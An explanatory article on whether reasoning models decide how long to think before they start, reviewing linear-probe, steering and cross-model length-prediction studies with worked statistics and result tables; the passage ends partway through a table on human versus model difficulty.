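# Do reasoning models plan how long to think before they start, and how can one test it?

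## Thinking tokens, activations and linear probes

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it gives its answer. OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ are early examples. The length of the chain of thought varies from question to question, from a few dozen tokens (words or fragments of words) to tens of thousands. Researchers can predict much of this variation from numbers recorded inside the model after it has read the question but before it has written anything. Some conclude that the model plans how long to think. Whether they are right depends on what those numbers represent and what the model does with them.

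### From question to answer

A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, in which it may try an approach, check a step, drop the approach and start over. It then writes a special end-of-thinking token, followed by the answer for the user. Thinking length is the number of tokens in the chain of thought. Thinking continues until the model writes the end-of-thinking token, unless it first reaches a cap set by the operator.

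This layout comes from training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how a first version of the model, R1-Zero, was trained by reinforcement learning. The model wrote sixteen attempts at each question, and a program rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer and for keeping the reasoning inside the designated tags. Although the reward had no term for length, responses grew longer throughout training, with a jump in length when the developers raised the cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

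The finished R1 also writes more for harder problems without being told to. It uses fewer than 100 tokens for a question like 1+1. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, it averaged 8,793 thinking tokens, with fewer than 7,000 on the simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) found the same tendency in *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 problems from Meta. Across about fifty combinations of model and thinking level, average token use grew roughly exponentially with problem difficulty. Their count includes the tokens in the question, so it measures thinking length only loosely.

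Both results measure difficulty by how badly models do on a problem. The link between difficulty and thinking length can disappear when difficulty is measured independently of model performance. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) grades logical constraint problems by how much work a conventional solver program has to do, and reports no consistent link between that work and the number of tokens the tested models wrote. Thinking length seems to follow how hard a problem is for the model, which need not match how hard it is in a formal sense. Thinking length and difficulty for the model are related closely enough that a researcher looking for one inside a model may well find the other.

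### One token at a time

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from the vectors at earlier positions into each position's vector, and further arithmetic then transforms the result. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation, and it usually has a few thousand entries.

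The model uses the activation at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The procedure then repeats on the longer text.

The end-of-thinking token is one entry in that vocabulary, so it has some probability at every step. Write p₁ for its probability at the first step, p₂ at the second, and so on. Along a given line of reasoning, the chance that the thinking stops after exactly *n* tokens is

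(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ) × pₙ₊₁

If the model had a 1 in 5,000 chance of ending its thinking at each token, it would think for about 5,000 tokens on average without storing that number or counting down to it. The typical thinking length for a question can therefore be predictable even if the model has no target length.

Attention in these models lets each position receive information from earlier tokens but not later ones. The activations at the last prompt token, just before the model starts writing, therefore depend only on the prompt. They are the same every time the prompt is run, apart from rounding differences in the hardware. Runs of the same prompt diverge only through sampling. Once two runs have sampled different tokens, they are continuing different texts, and one may reach a short solution while the other generates thousands of tokens following an approach that fails.

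A prediction of thinking length made at the last prompt token can be only so accurate, because each prompt gives one set of activations there and so only one predicted length. The prediction can account for differences in length between questions (between-question variance), but not for differences across repeated runs on the same question (within-question variance). Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, measured within-question variation in Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction-tuned model that is not a reasoning model. They drew ten responses to each question in a test set of school mathematics. On average, a response's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens.

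Every later position can attend to the activations at the last prompt token, so a signal stored there could in principle raise or lower the probability of the end-of-thinking token thousands of steps later. The architecture therefore allows models to plan how long they think, but this doesn't show that they do.

Reading activations requires access to a model's internals, so most published evidence on thinking length comes from open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-AI distilled many of these models from R1. The evidence may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

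### The linear probe

A linear probe is the simplest instrument for finding out what an activation contains. The researcher runs the model on many questions, records the activation *h* at the last prompt token in some layer, and notes how long the model went on to think. A linear regression then connects the two:

predicted length = w·h + b

*w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*. To compute w·h, we multiply each number by its weight and add up the results. *b* is a constant. Fitting the regression means finding the *w* and *b* that minimize the squared prediction errors on the training questions, and it doesn't change the model itself.

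A regression with thousands of weights can fit a modest set of questions closely by luck, so it should be judged only on questions that weren't used to fit it. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the first probe study of thinking length, fitted its probes on nine tenths of a mathematics dataset, with a penalty on large weights, and scored them on the rest.

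Papers in this literature often use three measures of success, which can give conflicting results. In an imaginary example, two probes are tested on four held-out questions, and probe B always predicts half of what probe A predicts.

| Question | Actual thinking length | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
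| 4 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |

Mean absolute error is the average difference, in tokens, between the predicted and actual lengths, ignoring sign. Probe A is off by 1,000, 0, 0 and 1,000 tokens, so its mean absolute error is 500. To judge whether an error is small, researchers usually compare it with that of a baseline that ignores the question and always predicts the median length. Here the median is 2,500 tokens and the baseline's error is 1,500. Probe B's error is also 1,500, so by this measure it is no better than the baseline.

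Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predicted and actual lengths rise and fall together on a straight line. It doesn't depend on their scale. Both probes have a correlation of 0.98.

R² is the share of the variance in length that the predictions explain. It equals one minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared distances from the mean length. Probe A has an R² of 0.86, while Probe B has an R² of −0.11, which is slightly worse than predicting the mean every time. R² cannot exceed the square of the correlation, so even a correlation of 0.8 leaves at least 36 per cent of the variance unexplained.

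Results on real models tend to look less impressive when measured as error in tokens than as correlations. Merzouk and colleagues probed three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at the last prompt token. The probe beat the median baseline on every dataset they reported, but on the natural-language datasets its error was still between 0.57 and 0.88 times the baseline's.

### What a length plan would have to be

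A signal inside the model counts as a length plan only if it is present before generation, it represents length itself rather than something correlated with length, and the model uses it to decide when to stop.

A successful probe at the last prompt token establishes that the signal is present before generation. The probe saw nothing but activations from before the first written token, so whatever it used was there by then. (A failed probe would prove less, since a model might hold the information in a form that a linear formula cannot read.)

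A probe can predict length accurately from a signal that represents something else. In one test in *How Much is Left?*, the prompt told the model to count down to zero from a number no greater than 300. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe predicted the length of the response to within 5.3 tokens on average, against 150.2 for the median baseline. But the starting number is in the prompt and determines the length, so the probe would do just as well if the activation held only that number. Mathematics problems raise the same difficulty in subtler ways. A surface cue, meaning a feature of the text such as its length, vocabulary or source dataset, may predict thinking length without any computation by the model. The model's internal estimate of how hard the problem is may also predict it. A regression uses whatever lowers its error, and its weights don't reveal which of these it has used.

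The probe also doesn't show that the model uses the signal. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes this as one of its main limitations. Researchers train the probe separately, after the model, so a good score shows that activations correlate with a property, but not whether the property affects the model's output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting models. Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations and found that erasing an easily probed property did not always harm the model's performance much.

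Giulianelli and colleagues, however, used a probe to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects, so that probe had found something the model relied on. A probe's accuracy does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Hewitt and Liang proposed retraining the probe on random labels to see how much of its score is memorisation, but a probe can pass that test while reading information the model never uses. Evidence of use has to come from intervening on the model, for example by steering (adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs) or by activation patching (replacing activations in one run with those from another).

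Sheng and colleagues write that reasoning models plan their thinking in advance. But Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for their own findings because they have not shown that the model uses the estimate they can read from its activations.

### Why it matters, and three views

For some purposes the distinction doesn't matter. A company that wants to forecast the cost of a query just needs an accurate number, and *Scout Before You Route* (2026) forecasts token counts by having a small model read the prompt. Forecasts could also help reduce needless thinking. According to *When2Think* (2026), R1-Distill, one of the distilled models, averages 1,199 tokens on the easiest problems of the MATH-500 benchmark, and a warning before generation could save much of that. A model can also be trained to make the decision explicitly. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet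 (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose a mode of reasoning with its first token, and cut its mean response from 4,796 tokens to 2,811. Ordinary reasoning models don't output such a choice. If they make one internally before they start reasoning, a long chain of thought is weaker evidence that the problem proved hard along the way.

There are three competing explanations for why thinking length is predictable. The first is that the model sets the length in advance, in a signal that later controls when it stops. The second is that the probe only detects the kind of problem, and problems of that kind happen to take long or short chains of thought. The third is that the length depends on what the model tries while reasoning and whether it works, so the activations at the last prompt token hold at most a rough expectation of the length. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning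 Language Models* (2025) gives some support to the third explanation. It finds that linear probes applied during the reasoning can recover roughly how far along the model is, though less well in long chains.

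## The case that models set their thinking length in advance

On the planning view, a reasoning model estimates how much reasoning a question needs while reading it. The activations at the last prompt token encode this estimate, which keeps the probability of the end-of-thinking token low until the model has written about that much.

Sheng and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They first show that a linear probe can predict thinking length from the model's activations on the question. They then find a direction in the activations along which harder questions lie further out, and report that pushing the activations along it lengthens or shortens the thinking, mainly by changing the score of the end-of-thinking token. They interpret the distance along this direction as the model's plan for how long to think.

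DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero had no term for length, but *Fuel Gauge* (2026), a study of reasoning models that take images as well as text, suggests that training can still favour predictable lengths. It describes two opposing pressures. The reward model, a program that scores outputs during training, tends to give long reasoning higher scores. But once an output is good enough, more reasoning adds little reward and moves the model further from the version it started from, which the training procedure penalises. The model should therefore learn to write chains of thought that are short but sufficient, so their length should depend on how hard the question is. Across several models and subjects, the study finds a consistent relationship between length and accuracy, its stand-in for difficulty.

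This argument gives a reason for length to follow difficulty, but it doesn't show that the model estimates difficulty before it starts. A model that stopped as soon as it had a good answer would also write short but sufficient chains of thought, without any estimate in advance, so evidence for planning has to come from before the first token.

### Predicting thinking length from the question

In a poster at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Sheng and colleagues tested five main models on questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They used the same prompt for every question, instructing the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. Four of the models were R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen models, and the fifth was QwQ-32B.

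They ran each question eight times and stopped any run that reached 16,384 tokens. They sampled at temperature 0.6, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely. DeepSeek recommends this setting to keep its models from repeating themselves endlessly. The project took about 80 days of computing time on A100 graphics processors, mostly to generate the answers.

For each question, Sheng and colleagues recorded the activation in every layer at the marker that opens the chain of thought, which is the last prompt token. They then fitted a separate regression for each layer to predict thinking length, using a method called Lasso. It looks for the weights and the constant that minimise

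sum of squared errors + α × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

where *d* is the number of entries in the activation. The second term adds a cost for every weight in proportion to its size. It drives many weights to exactly zero, so the prediction rests on a limited number of entries. Sheng and colleagues set α to 10.

The correlation between predicted and actual thinking length exceeded 0.8 in all five models. In the paper's opening example, from one of the distilled Qwen models, it was 0.84, so the predictions account for at most 71 per cent of the variance. The paper lists its reliance on Qwen models as a limitation, but an appendix adds R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is built on Meta's Llama. Its correlation was between 0.842 and 0.848 in layers 25 to 30. The result therefore holds for two families of base model, though DeepSeek distilled the Llama model from R1, as it did the distilled Qwen models.

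Sheng and colleagues also found that the correlation rises with depth, and suggest that planning ability develops in the later layers. Some rise is unavoidable because the last prompt token is the same marker for every question, so its vector is identical for all of them before the first layer. Attention has to bring in any information about the question that the probe later uses. The rise shows that the model gathers information relevant to length at this position, but not what that information is.

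Information about length also does not always keep accumulating up to the top of the network. In the Llama model, the correlation is flat across the six layers reported. Merzouk and colleagues fitted a probe at each layer of Qwen3-4B to predict, at every position in the answer, how many tokens remained. The predictions improved mostly across the middle third of the network and not at all across the upper third. They cite work by Shahout and colleagues in which layers 8 to 15 were the most informative.

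### One run or the mean of eight

Sheng and colleagues average a model's accuracy over the eight runs of each question, but they don't state whether the probe has to predict the thinking length of one run or the mean length of all eight. The meaning of the 0.84 correlation depends heavily on which they used.

Call the between-question variance B and the average within-question variance W. The length of a single run has a variance of B + W. Averaging eight runs divides the second part by eight. Since a prediction made at the last prompt token can only follow differences between questions, even a perfect one has a limited correlation with the target:

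single run: √(B / (B + W))

mean of eight runs: √(B / (B + W/8))

If W is half of B, the correlation can be at most 0.82 for single runs and 0.97 for means of eight runs. A correlation of 0.84 would therefore be impossible for single runs but unremarkable for means of eight.

If the probe's correlation of 0.84 is with the length of a single run, at least 71 per cent of the variance in thinking length must lie between questions. Fairly little would then be determined during the reasoning, as we would expect if models plan their length in advance. If the correlation is with the mean length of eight runs, the share between questions could be as low as 23 per cent. At 23 per cent, the same probe would correlate with individual runs at only 0.48, and most of the variation would arise after the model had started to write.

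Neither target is ideal. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) treats the output length for a given prompt as a draw from a distribution, and finds that this distribution tends to have a heavy tail, with occasional very long outputs pulling the mean far above the typical length. It criticises earlier predictors for learning from one sampled length per prompt, which it considers an unreliable training signal. But a single extreme run can also distort a mean of eight runs, though it would barely move the median. Runs that reach the cap of 16,384 tokens are cut off before they finish, so the longest chains of thought appear in the data truncated or not at all.

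### The same signal in ordinary models

Merzouk and colleagues looked for signs that models without reasoning training carry an estimate of how much they still have to write. They did so because they had observed that such models write answers of very regular length. For example, a school arithmetic problem usually gets three to five lines of working, and a question about a date gets one short clause.

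They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B on seven datasets. In two of these, the model has to count up to a given number or down from it. The other five are GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions that need reasoning), OpenThoughts-1k (problems that call for long reasoning) and TriviaQA (short factual questions). The models could write up to 1,024 tokens, and the researchers discarded every answer that reached this limit. Their probes predicted the length of the whole answer from the activations of all layers at the last prompt token. The researchers trained each probe three times from different random starting points, and the results differed by less than one token.

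The table gives the probe's mean absolute error in tokens, then that of the median baseline, then the ratio of the two.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42 / 59 (0.72) | 80 / 116 (0.69) | 75 / 85 (0.88) |
| MATH | 115 / 166 (0.69) | 132 / 194 (0.68) | 132 / 175 (0.76) |
| MMLU-Pro | 117 / 204 (0.57) | 135 / 205 (0.66) | 132 / 196 (0.67) |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 142 / 212 (0.67) | 199 / 273 (0.73) | 165 / 196 (0.84) |
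| TriviaQA | 44 / 58 (0.76) | 111 / 161 (0.69) | not run |
| Counting up | 30 / 150 (0.20) | 31 / 148 (0.21) | 135 / 263 (0.51) |
| Counting down | 5 / 150 (0.04) | 8 / 151 (0.06) | 36 / 265 (0.14) |

The errors on the natural-language datasets are large, but part of each comes from the variation between repeated answers to the same question. For Llama on GSM8K that variation is about 35 tokens, and the probe covers 69 per cent of the distance between it and the baseline's error of 59. (A regression on the wording of the question alone covers 34 per cent.)

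The counting tasks show that the probe's error also depends on how the model stores the information. The prompt fixes the length in both tasks, but on Llama the error is more than five times as large for counting up as for counting down.

Both research groups used MATH, so a rough comparison is possible. If lengths were normally distributed, a probe with correlation *r* would have an error ratio of √(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.84 would then give a ratio of 0.54, while the table's ratios of 0.68 to 0.76 would imply correlations between about 0.65 and 0.73. At face value, these figures suggest that thinking length in reasoning models is more predictable than answer length in ordinary models, but lengths aren't normally distributed, and the 1,024-token limit removed the longest answers. If Sheng and colleagues averaged eight runs, the averaging alone could explain the gap.

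It is unclear how far these results apply to long reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the five main models that Sheng and colleagues tested thought for between 3,029 and 4,317 tokens on average, roughly three to four times the longest answer that Merzouk and colleagues could include. Merzouk and colleagues' filter also removed a larger share of answers where answers were long. For Llama, it removed about 15 per cent on MATH and between 31 and 37.5 per cent on OpenThoughts-1k. They repeated the experiment once on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and found the signal there too, but only on school mathematics.

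A language model can hold usable information about the length of its output before it writes anything, even without reasoning training, and the same is probably true of reasoning models. This makes the planning view more plausible, since a reasoning model wouldn't have to learn to estimate length from scratch. It also means that finding such information in a reasoning model isn't, by itself, evidence of a special mechanism for allocating thought.

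The error figures for short worked solutions are unlikely to apply to long chains of thought. A short solution has a conventional form that depends largely on the type of question, but a chain of thought of several thousand tokens may contain failed attempts and repeated checks, which can differ from one run to the next.

In the first version of their paper, Merzouk and colleagues called their result evidence of a "plan-like internal representation of output length", with the caveat that the model might not use it causally. They dropped that description in the second version, even though they added a steering experiment in which they changed the length of Llama's answers by pushing activations along the probe's direction. They argue that steering shows only that someone can use the direction to control length, not that the model uses it without intervention. Showing that, they write, would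 require patching or removing the activity that naturally occurs along the direction. Sheng and colleagues accept weaker evidence. They count a successful probe as support for planning, and successful steering as evidence that the model uses the plan.

### Other choices that models make early

There is some evidence that models settle other matters before they start writing, which would make it less surprising if they also planned length. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), linear probes predicted whether a reasoning model would call a tool (an external program it can use to complete a task) from activations recorded before the first reasoning token. The probes were tested on two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, with two benchmarks each. They were right more than 95 per cent of the time in three of the four combinations and more than 90 per cent in the other. Pushing Qwen3-4B's activations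 towards or away from a tool call reversed some of its decisions, and stronger pushes reversed more.

Sheng and colleagues cite two similar findings. Dong and colleagues found signs that models settle on both an answer to a multiple-choice question and a level of confidence before they respond. Researchers at Anthropic traced the computations inside Claude while it wrote poetry and found that it chose a rhyme word before writing the line that ended with that word.

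These results answer a possible objection to the planning view, that a system producing one token at a time cannot prepare anything further ahead. The tool-call result is especially relevant because the call comes after the chain of thought, which may be many tokens after the early signal that predicts it.

It also supports the planning view more directly. If a model has already decided what to do, the time it needs to decide can't explain how long it keeps reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* raises the possibility that some of the reasoning is performative. Something else would then have to determine its length, which could be an allowance set in advance or a habit of writing a certain amount for a certain kind of question.

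But the analogy between thinking length and a tool call is limited. A tool call is a single yes-or-no choice, and the prompt often makes it obvious. For example, a question about today's weather requires a lookup. Thinking length can take any of thousands of values, and the model never outputs the length itself. The rhyme is closer to a plan in the strict sense, because the researchers traced it through the computation to the word the model wrote. To get similar evidence for thinking length, researchers would have to trace a signal from the last prompt token to the end-of-thinking token.

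The accuracy of the tool-call probes also dropped once the models started to reason, and was lowest about 5 per cent of the way through the chain of thought. Perhaps the reasoning made the decision open to change again, or perhaps the information moved into a form that the probes couldn't decode. If the first explanation is right and also applies to length, the signal at the last prompt token would be a starting estimate that may change during reasoning.

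### Further predictors and a negative result

Engineers did most of the later work on predicting length. A company that serves many users at once can schedule their requests better if it knows how long each will take. In Merzouk and colleagues' account of how the methods developed, Zheng and colleagues had the model estimate the length of its own response, Qiu and colleagues used a small separate model to predict length from the prompt, and Shahout and colleagues used the main model's activations.

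*LEAP* (2026) also uses the main model's activations, on the grounds that they reflect both the prompt and the model that will answer it. A separate text encoder processes only the prompt. *Robust Length Prediction* also takes its input from the main model's last layer. These systems make it less likely that Sheng and colleagues' result is an accident of one dataset or regression method. But a scheduler can use the signal whether or not it is a plan, so the scheduler's success is not evidence of planning.

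*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with planning. It uses probes on the activations at the start of the chain of thought to predict its total length. On most tasks, the correlations were unstable and often low. They were high on two tasks, Parity and Subsum, but the amount of reasoning in those tasks depends on the length of the input, which is directly available to the model. The probes predicted poorly on a third task, Cycle, where the amount of reasoning depends on the path between two points in a graph, and the length of that path can't be determined from the length of the prompt.

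The tasks differ too much from competition mathematics for this to count as a failed replication of Sheng and colleagues. A defender of the planning view could also argue that a model following a fixed procedure has no need to plan how much to write. Still, the result limits what a plan could be. If a model set itself a budget for effort regardless of what the question turned out to require, its early activations should predict length on every task, but on Cycle they don't, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

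Alternatively, the model might forecast how much work lies ahead. A forecast can still serve as a plan if the model acts on it, but it can be accurate only when the prompt indicates how much work the problem will take. The wording of a competition problem often indicates its subject and some of its difficulty, so a probe could reach a high correlation on MATH just by recognising the type of problem.

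## The case that the probe reads the problem and not a plan

On the second view, the activations at the last prompt token encode the problem's subject, the form of answer it needs and roughly how hard it is. Some kinds of problem take longer than others, and a probe fitted to enough examples learns which ones. It can then predict thinking length even if the model has made no estimate of it. Similarly, a teacher can look at an exam paper and predict which questions will take the class longest, whether or not the students have planned their time.

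The correlations above 0.8 that Sheng and colleagues report are compatible with this explanation, because a probe needs very little information to reach them. Suppose half the questions in a dataset are of a kind that takes 2,000 tokens on average, and half are of a kind that takes 6,000. Within each kind, lengths have a standard deviation of 1,500 tokens. Each kind's average is 2,000 tokens from the overall mean, so the difference between kinds contributes 2,000² = 4,000,000 to the variance. The variation within kinds contributes 1,500² = 2,250,000. A probe that only distinguishes the two kinds explains 4,000,000 / 6,250,000, or 64 per cent, of the variance, so its correlation with the actual lengths is √0.64 = 0.8.

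Both views predict a high correlation, so the correlation can't distinguish between them. A more informative test is to predict one model's output length from a different model's activations, which could not contain the first model's plan.

### Predicting one model's length from another's activations

Aristides Milios and Christopher Pal did this in *Scout Before You Route*. They wanted a router, a program that sends each question to one of several models, to avoid paying for long outputs where a cheaper model would do. They ran each prompt through a "scout", a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B that they did not train further or use to generate text. From eight of its layers, they took the activation at the last token and the average activation over all the prompt's tokens.

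They then fitted a separate linear probe for each of five candidates to predict the logarithm of the candidate's mean output length. The candidates were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at low and medium effort, its larger gpt-oss-120b at medium and high effort, and DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash. Effort is a setting for how much the model should think. Output length includes the final answer, so it is somewhat greater than thinking length.

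Four of the nine datasets contain programming problems: LiveCodeBench, APPS, BigCodeBench and CodeContests. Omni-MATH and AIME contain competition mathematics, while MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA test academic knowledge. BIG-Bench Extra Hard combines 23 reasoning tasks in different formats. The probes were trained on 275 to 550 problems per dataset.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the R² of the scout's probe on test problems. The second is the R² of a prediction that uses only the lengths of what the other four candidates wrote for the same problem, and no activations.

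| Dataset | gpt-oss-20b, low | gpt-oss-20b, medium | deepseek-v4-flash | gpt-oss-120b, medium | gpt-oss-120b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.71 / 0.96 | 0.72 / 0.92 | 0.73 / 0.95 | 0.75 / 0.94 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.68 / 0.60 | 0.66 / 0.86 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.72 / 0.87 | 0.73 / 0.88 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 / 0.42 | 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.26 / 0.62 | 0.62 / 0.76 | 0.45 / 0.67 |
| AIME | 0.41 / 0.52 | 0.44 / 0.85 | 0.50 / 0.79 | 0.49 / 0.86 | 0.51 / 0.87 |
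| APPS | 0.56 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.88 | 0.68 / 0.88 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.86 | 0.47 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.85 | 0.45 / 0.67 |
| CodeContests | 0.46 / 0.67 | 0.35 / 0.83 | 0.52 / 0.80 | 0.42 / 0.88 | 0.43 / 0.86 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.64 | 0.22 / 0.46 | 0.63 / 0.77 | 0.34 / 0.54 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 0.56 / −0.01 | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.72 | 0.90 / 0.75 | 0.84 / 0.69 |

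On LiveCodeBench and Omni-MATH, the scout's R² is at least 0.66 for every candidate. That implies correlations of at least 0.81, about what Sheng and colleagues found with each model's own activations. The comparison is loose because Milios and Pal use different models and problems, and they predict the logarithm of output length, which reduces the influence of very long outputs. Still, a predictor can evidently reach a correlation of this size without access to the model that will do the thinking.

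The second numbers show to what extent the same problems take long for different candidates. With one exception, the other candidates' lengths explain between 42 and 96 per cent of the variance in a candidate's lengths. Some of this similarity may come from shared training, because four of the five candidates are gpt-oss models. The deepseek-v4-flash column is less affected, since the four models used to predict its lengths all come from another developer. In that column, the explained variance ranges from 46 per cent on SuperGPQA to 92 per cent on LiveCodeBench.

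With thinking on, deepseek-v4-flash writes 11 to 33 times as much as with thinking off, but the problems that produce long outputs in one mode tend to do so in the other. The correlations between log output lengths in the two modes range from 0.66 to 0.76. Whatever makes some problems produce longer outputs therefore affects length even when the model writes no chain of thought.

Milios and Pal also tried predicting a single length for each question from the scout's activations, then adjusting it by each candidate's average. For some candidates, this did about as well as a probe fitted to that candidate. But for gpt-oss-20b at low effort, the scout's activations predict its length better than the other candidates' actual lengths do on five of the nine datasets, so they must hold information beyond a single length shared by all candidates.

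The method fails when a model's output length depends on its own malfunctions. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the non-reasoning models that Milios and Pal tested separately, got stuck repeating itself on 9 to 12 per cent of mathematics problems until it reached a 16,000-token cap. No method they tried predicted its output lengths with an R² above 0.22, and other models' lengths did not predict them well either.

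### How small the scout can be

If the scout had to solve part of a problem to predict how long other models would take, a more capable scout should forecast much better. Milios and Pal tested this with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how much money a router saves, at equal accuracy, by using the probe's forecasts instead of assuming that each candidate writes its median length.

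Savings stopped growing once the scout reached about 2 billion parameters. Scouts from 1.7 to 14 billion saved between 24.9 and 28.8 per cent on LiveCodeBench, between 27.9 and 30.7 on Omni-MATH and between 19.4 and 20.7 on MMLU-Pro, and the larger ones did not consistently save more. Even the 0.6-billion scout saved 24.1, 27.9 and 17.0 per cent on the same three benchmarks, in that order.

Money saved is only a rough measure of how well a scout predicts, and R² does improve somewhat with scout size. On MMLU-Pro, the average R² rose from 0.33 with the 0.6-billion-parameter scout to 0.40 at 1.7 billion and 0.44 at 4 billion. On Omni-MATH it rose less, from 0.61 to 0.65 and 0.66. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family, still reached 0.58 on Omni-MATH. Models this small are unlikely to solve many olympiad problems, so most of the usable information probably comes from recognising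 the problem rather than working on it.

The scout's success shows that a probe can do well using information available outside the model that will think, without detecting any decision by that model about how long to think. Such a decision would presumably depend on the model's own abilities, training and effort setting, none of which the scout has access to.

It doesn't rule out, though, that the scout's activations contain an estimate of its own output length, like those of the models that Merzouk and colleagues probed. The scout would have answered the prompt if allowed to, and on Omni-MATH it was itself a reasoning model. Such an estimate would correlate with the candidates' lengths because problems that lead to long outputs from one model tend to do so for every model.

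### A model's own activations against another's

If models plan how long to think, a model's own activations should predict its thinking length better than another model's activations do, given the same probe and the same questions. No published study appears to have made this comparison for length. Milios and Pal probed only the scout's activations, not the candidates'.

Papers on scheduling do claim an advantage for the model's own activations. *OUTLETS* (2026) makes much the same argument for them as *LEAP*. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) reports that its predictor, which reuses the answering model's activations, avoids the generalisation failures of separate predictors. But the separate predictors in this literature are often small text models that engineers fine-tune on length labels, so they differ from the activation-based predictors in method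 as well as in model.

The prediction method alone can make a large difference. Milios and Pal fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict length, and also fitted a linear probe to the same model without fine-tuning it. On Omni-MATH, the probe saved 31.9 per cent and the fine-tuned model 20.0 per cent. If a scheduler does better with a probe on the main model's activations than with a fine-tuned text model, the gain may therefore come from using a probe rather than from using the main model's activations.

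Researchers have compared own and foreign predictors more directly for other properties, and the model's own usually have little or no advantage:

- *LLM Router* (2026) predicts whether a model will answer correctly. Activations from other models consistently did better than the model's own, although the examples it names are large Qwen models, so size may be part of the reason.
- *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had language models predict whether answers were correct, across five model families and sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Models showed no consistent advantage in predicting their own correctness.
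- *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) is the closest in spirit, because it looks for a plan before generation. Eight text models drew pictures on a grid, and probes on each model's prompt activations predicted which cells it would fill. The study then fitted each model's probes to the other models' drawings. Only one of the eight models predicted its own drawings best, and the average advantage for a model's own drawings was 0.015.

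These results make a private length signal less likely, but an average over all questions could hide one. When two models behave alike, a probe can use either model's activations, so any advantage from using a model's own activations should appear on questions where the models differ. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) reports that Ashuach and colleagues found this pattern when probing for correctness, where questions that only one of the two models gets right can reveal differences between probes on a model's own activations and probes on the other model's.

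Such an effect could exist in thinking length. Milios and Pal used the scout to predict the ratio between two candidates' lengths on the same question, with an R² between 0.06 and 0.47, depending on the dataset. Between 48 and 85 per cent of the variation in that ratio depended on the question, so much of it was predictable in principle. What the scout missed might be due to a model's own plan, or to ordinary differences in what each model finds hard, which its own activations could also reflect.

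### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

If the probe detects a property of the problem, difficulty is the obvious candidate, but a problem's difficulty for people can differ from its difficulty for the model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately, using about 4,000 questions from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), taken by secondary school students. Each question has a difficulty score calculated from the students' results by a method similar to chess ratings. The researchers also ran language models on each question several times and recorded how often the models succeeded.

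They then trained linear probes to predict each kind of difficulty from activations recorded before generation. For comparison, they fitted one regression on the question's vocabulary (using TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in a question but rare elsewhere) and another on its word count alone. The table gives Spearman correlations, which depend only on how the questions are ranked.

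| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | gpt-oss-20b, low | gpt-oss-20b, medium | gpt-oss-20b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human difficulty** | | | | | |
| Activations | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Vocabulary | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Word count | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Model's success rate** | | | | | |
| Activations | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
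| Vocabulary | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Word count | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

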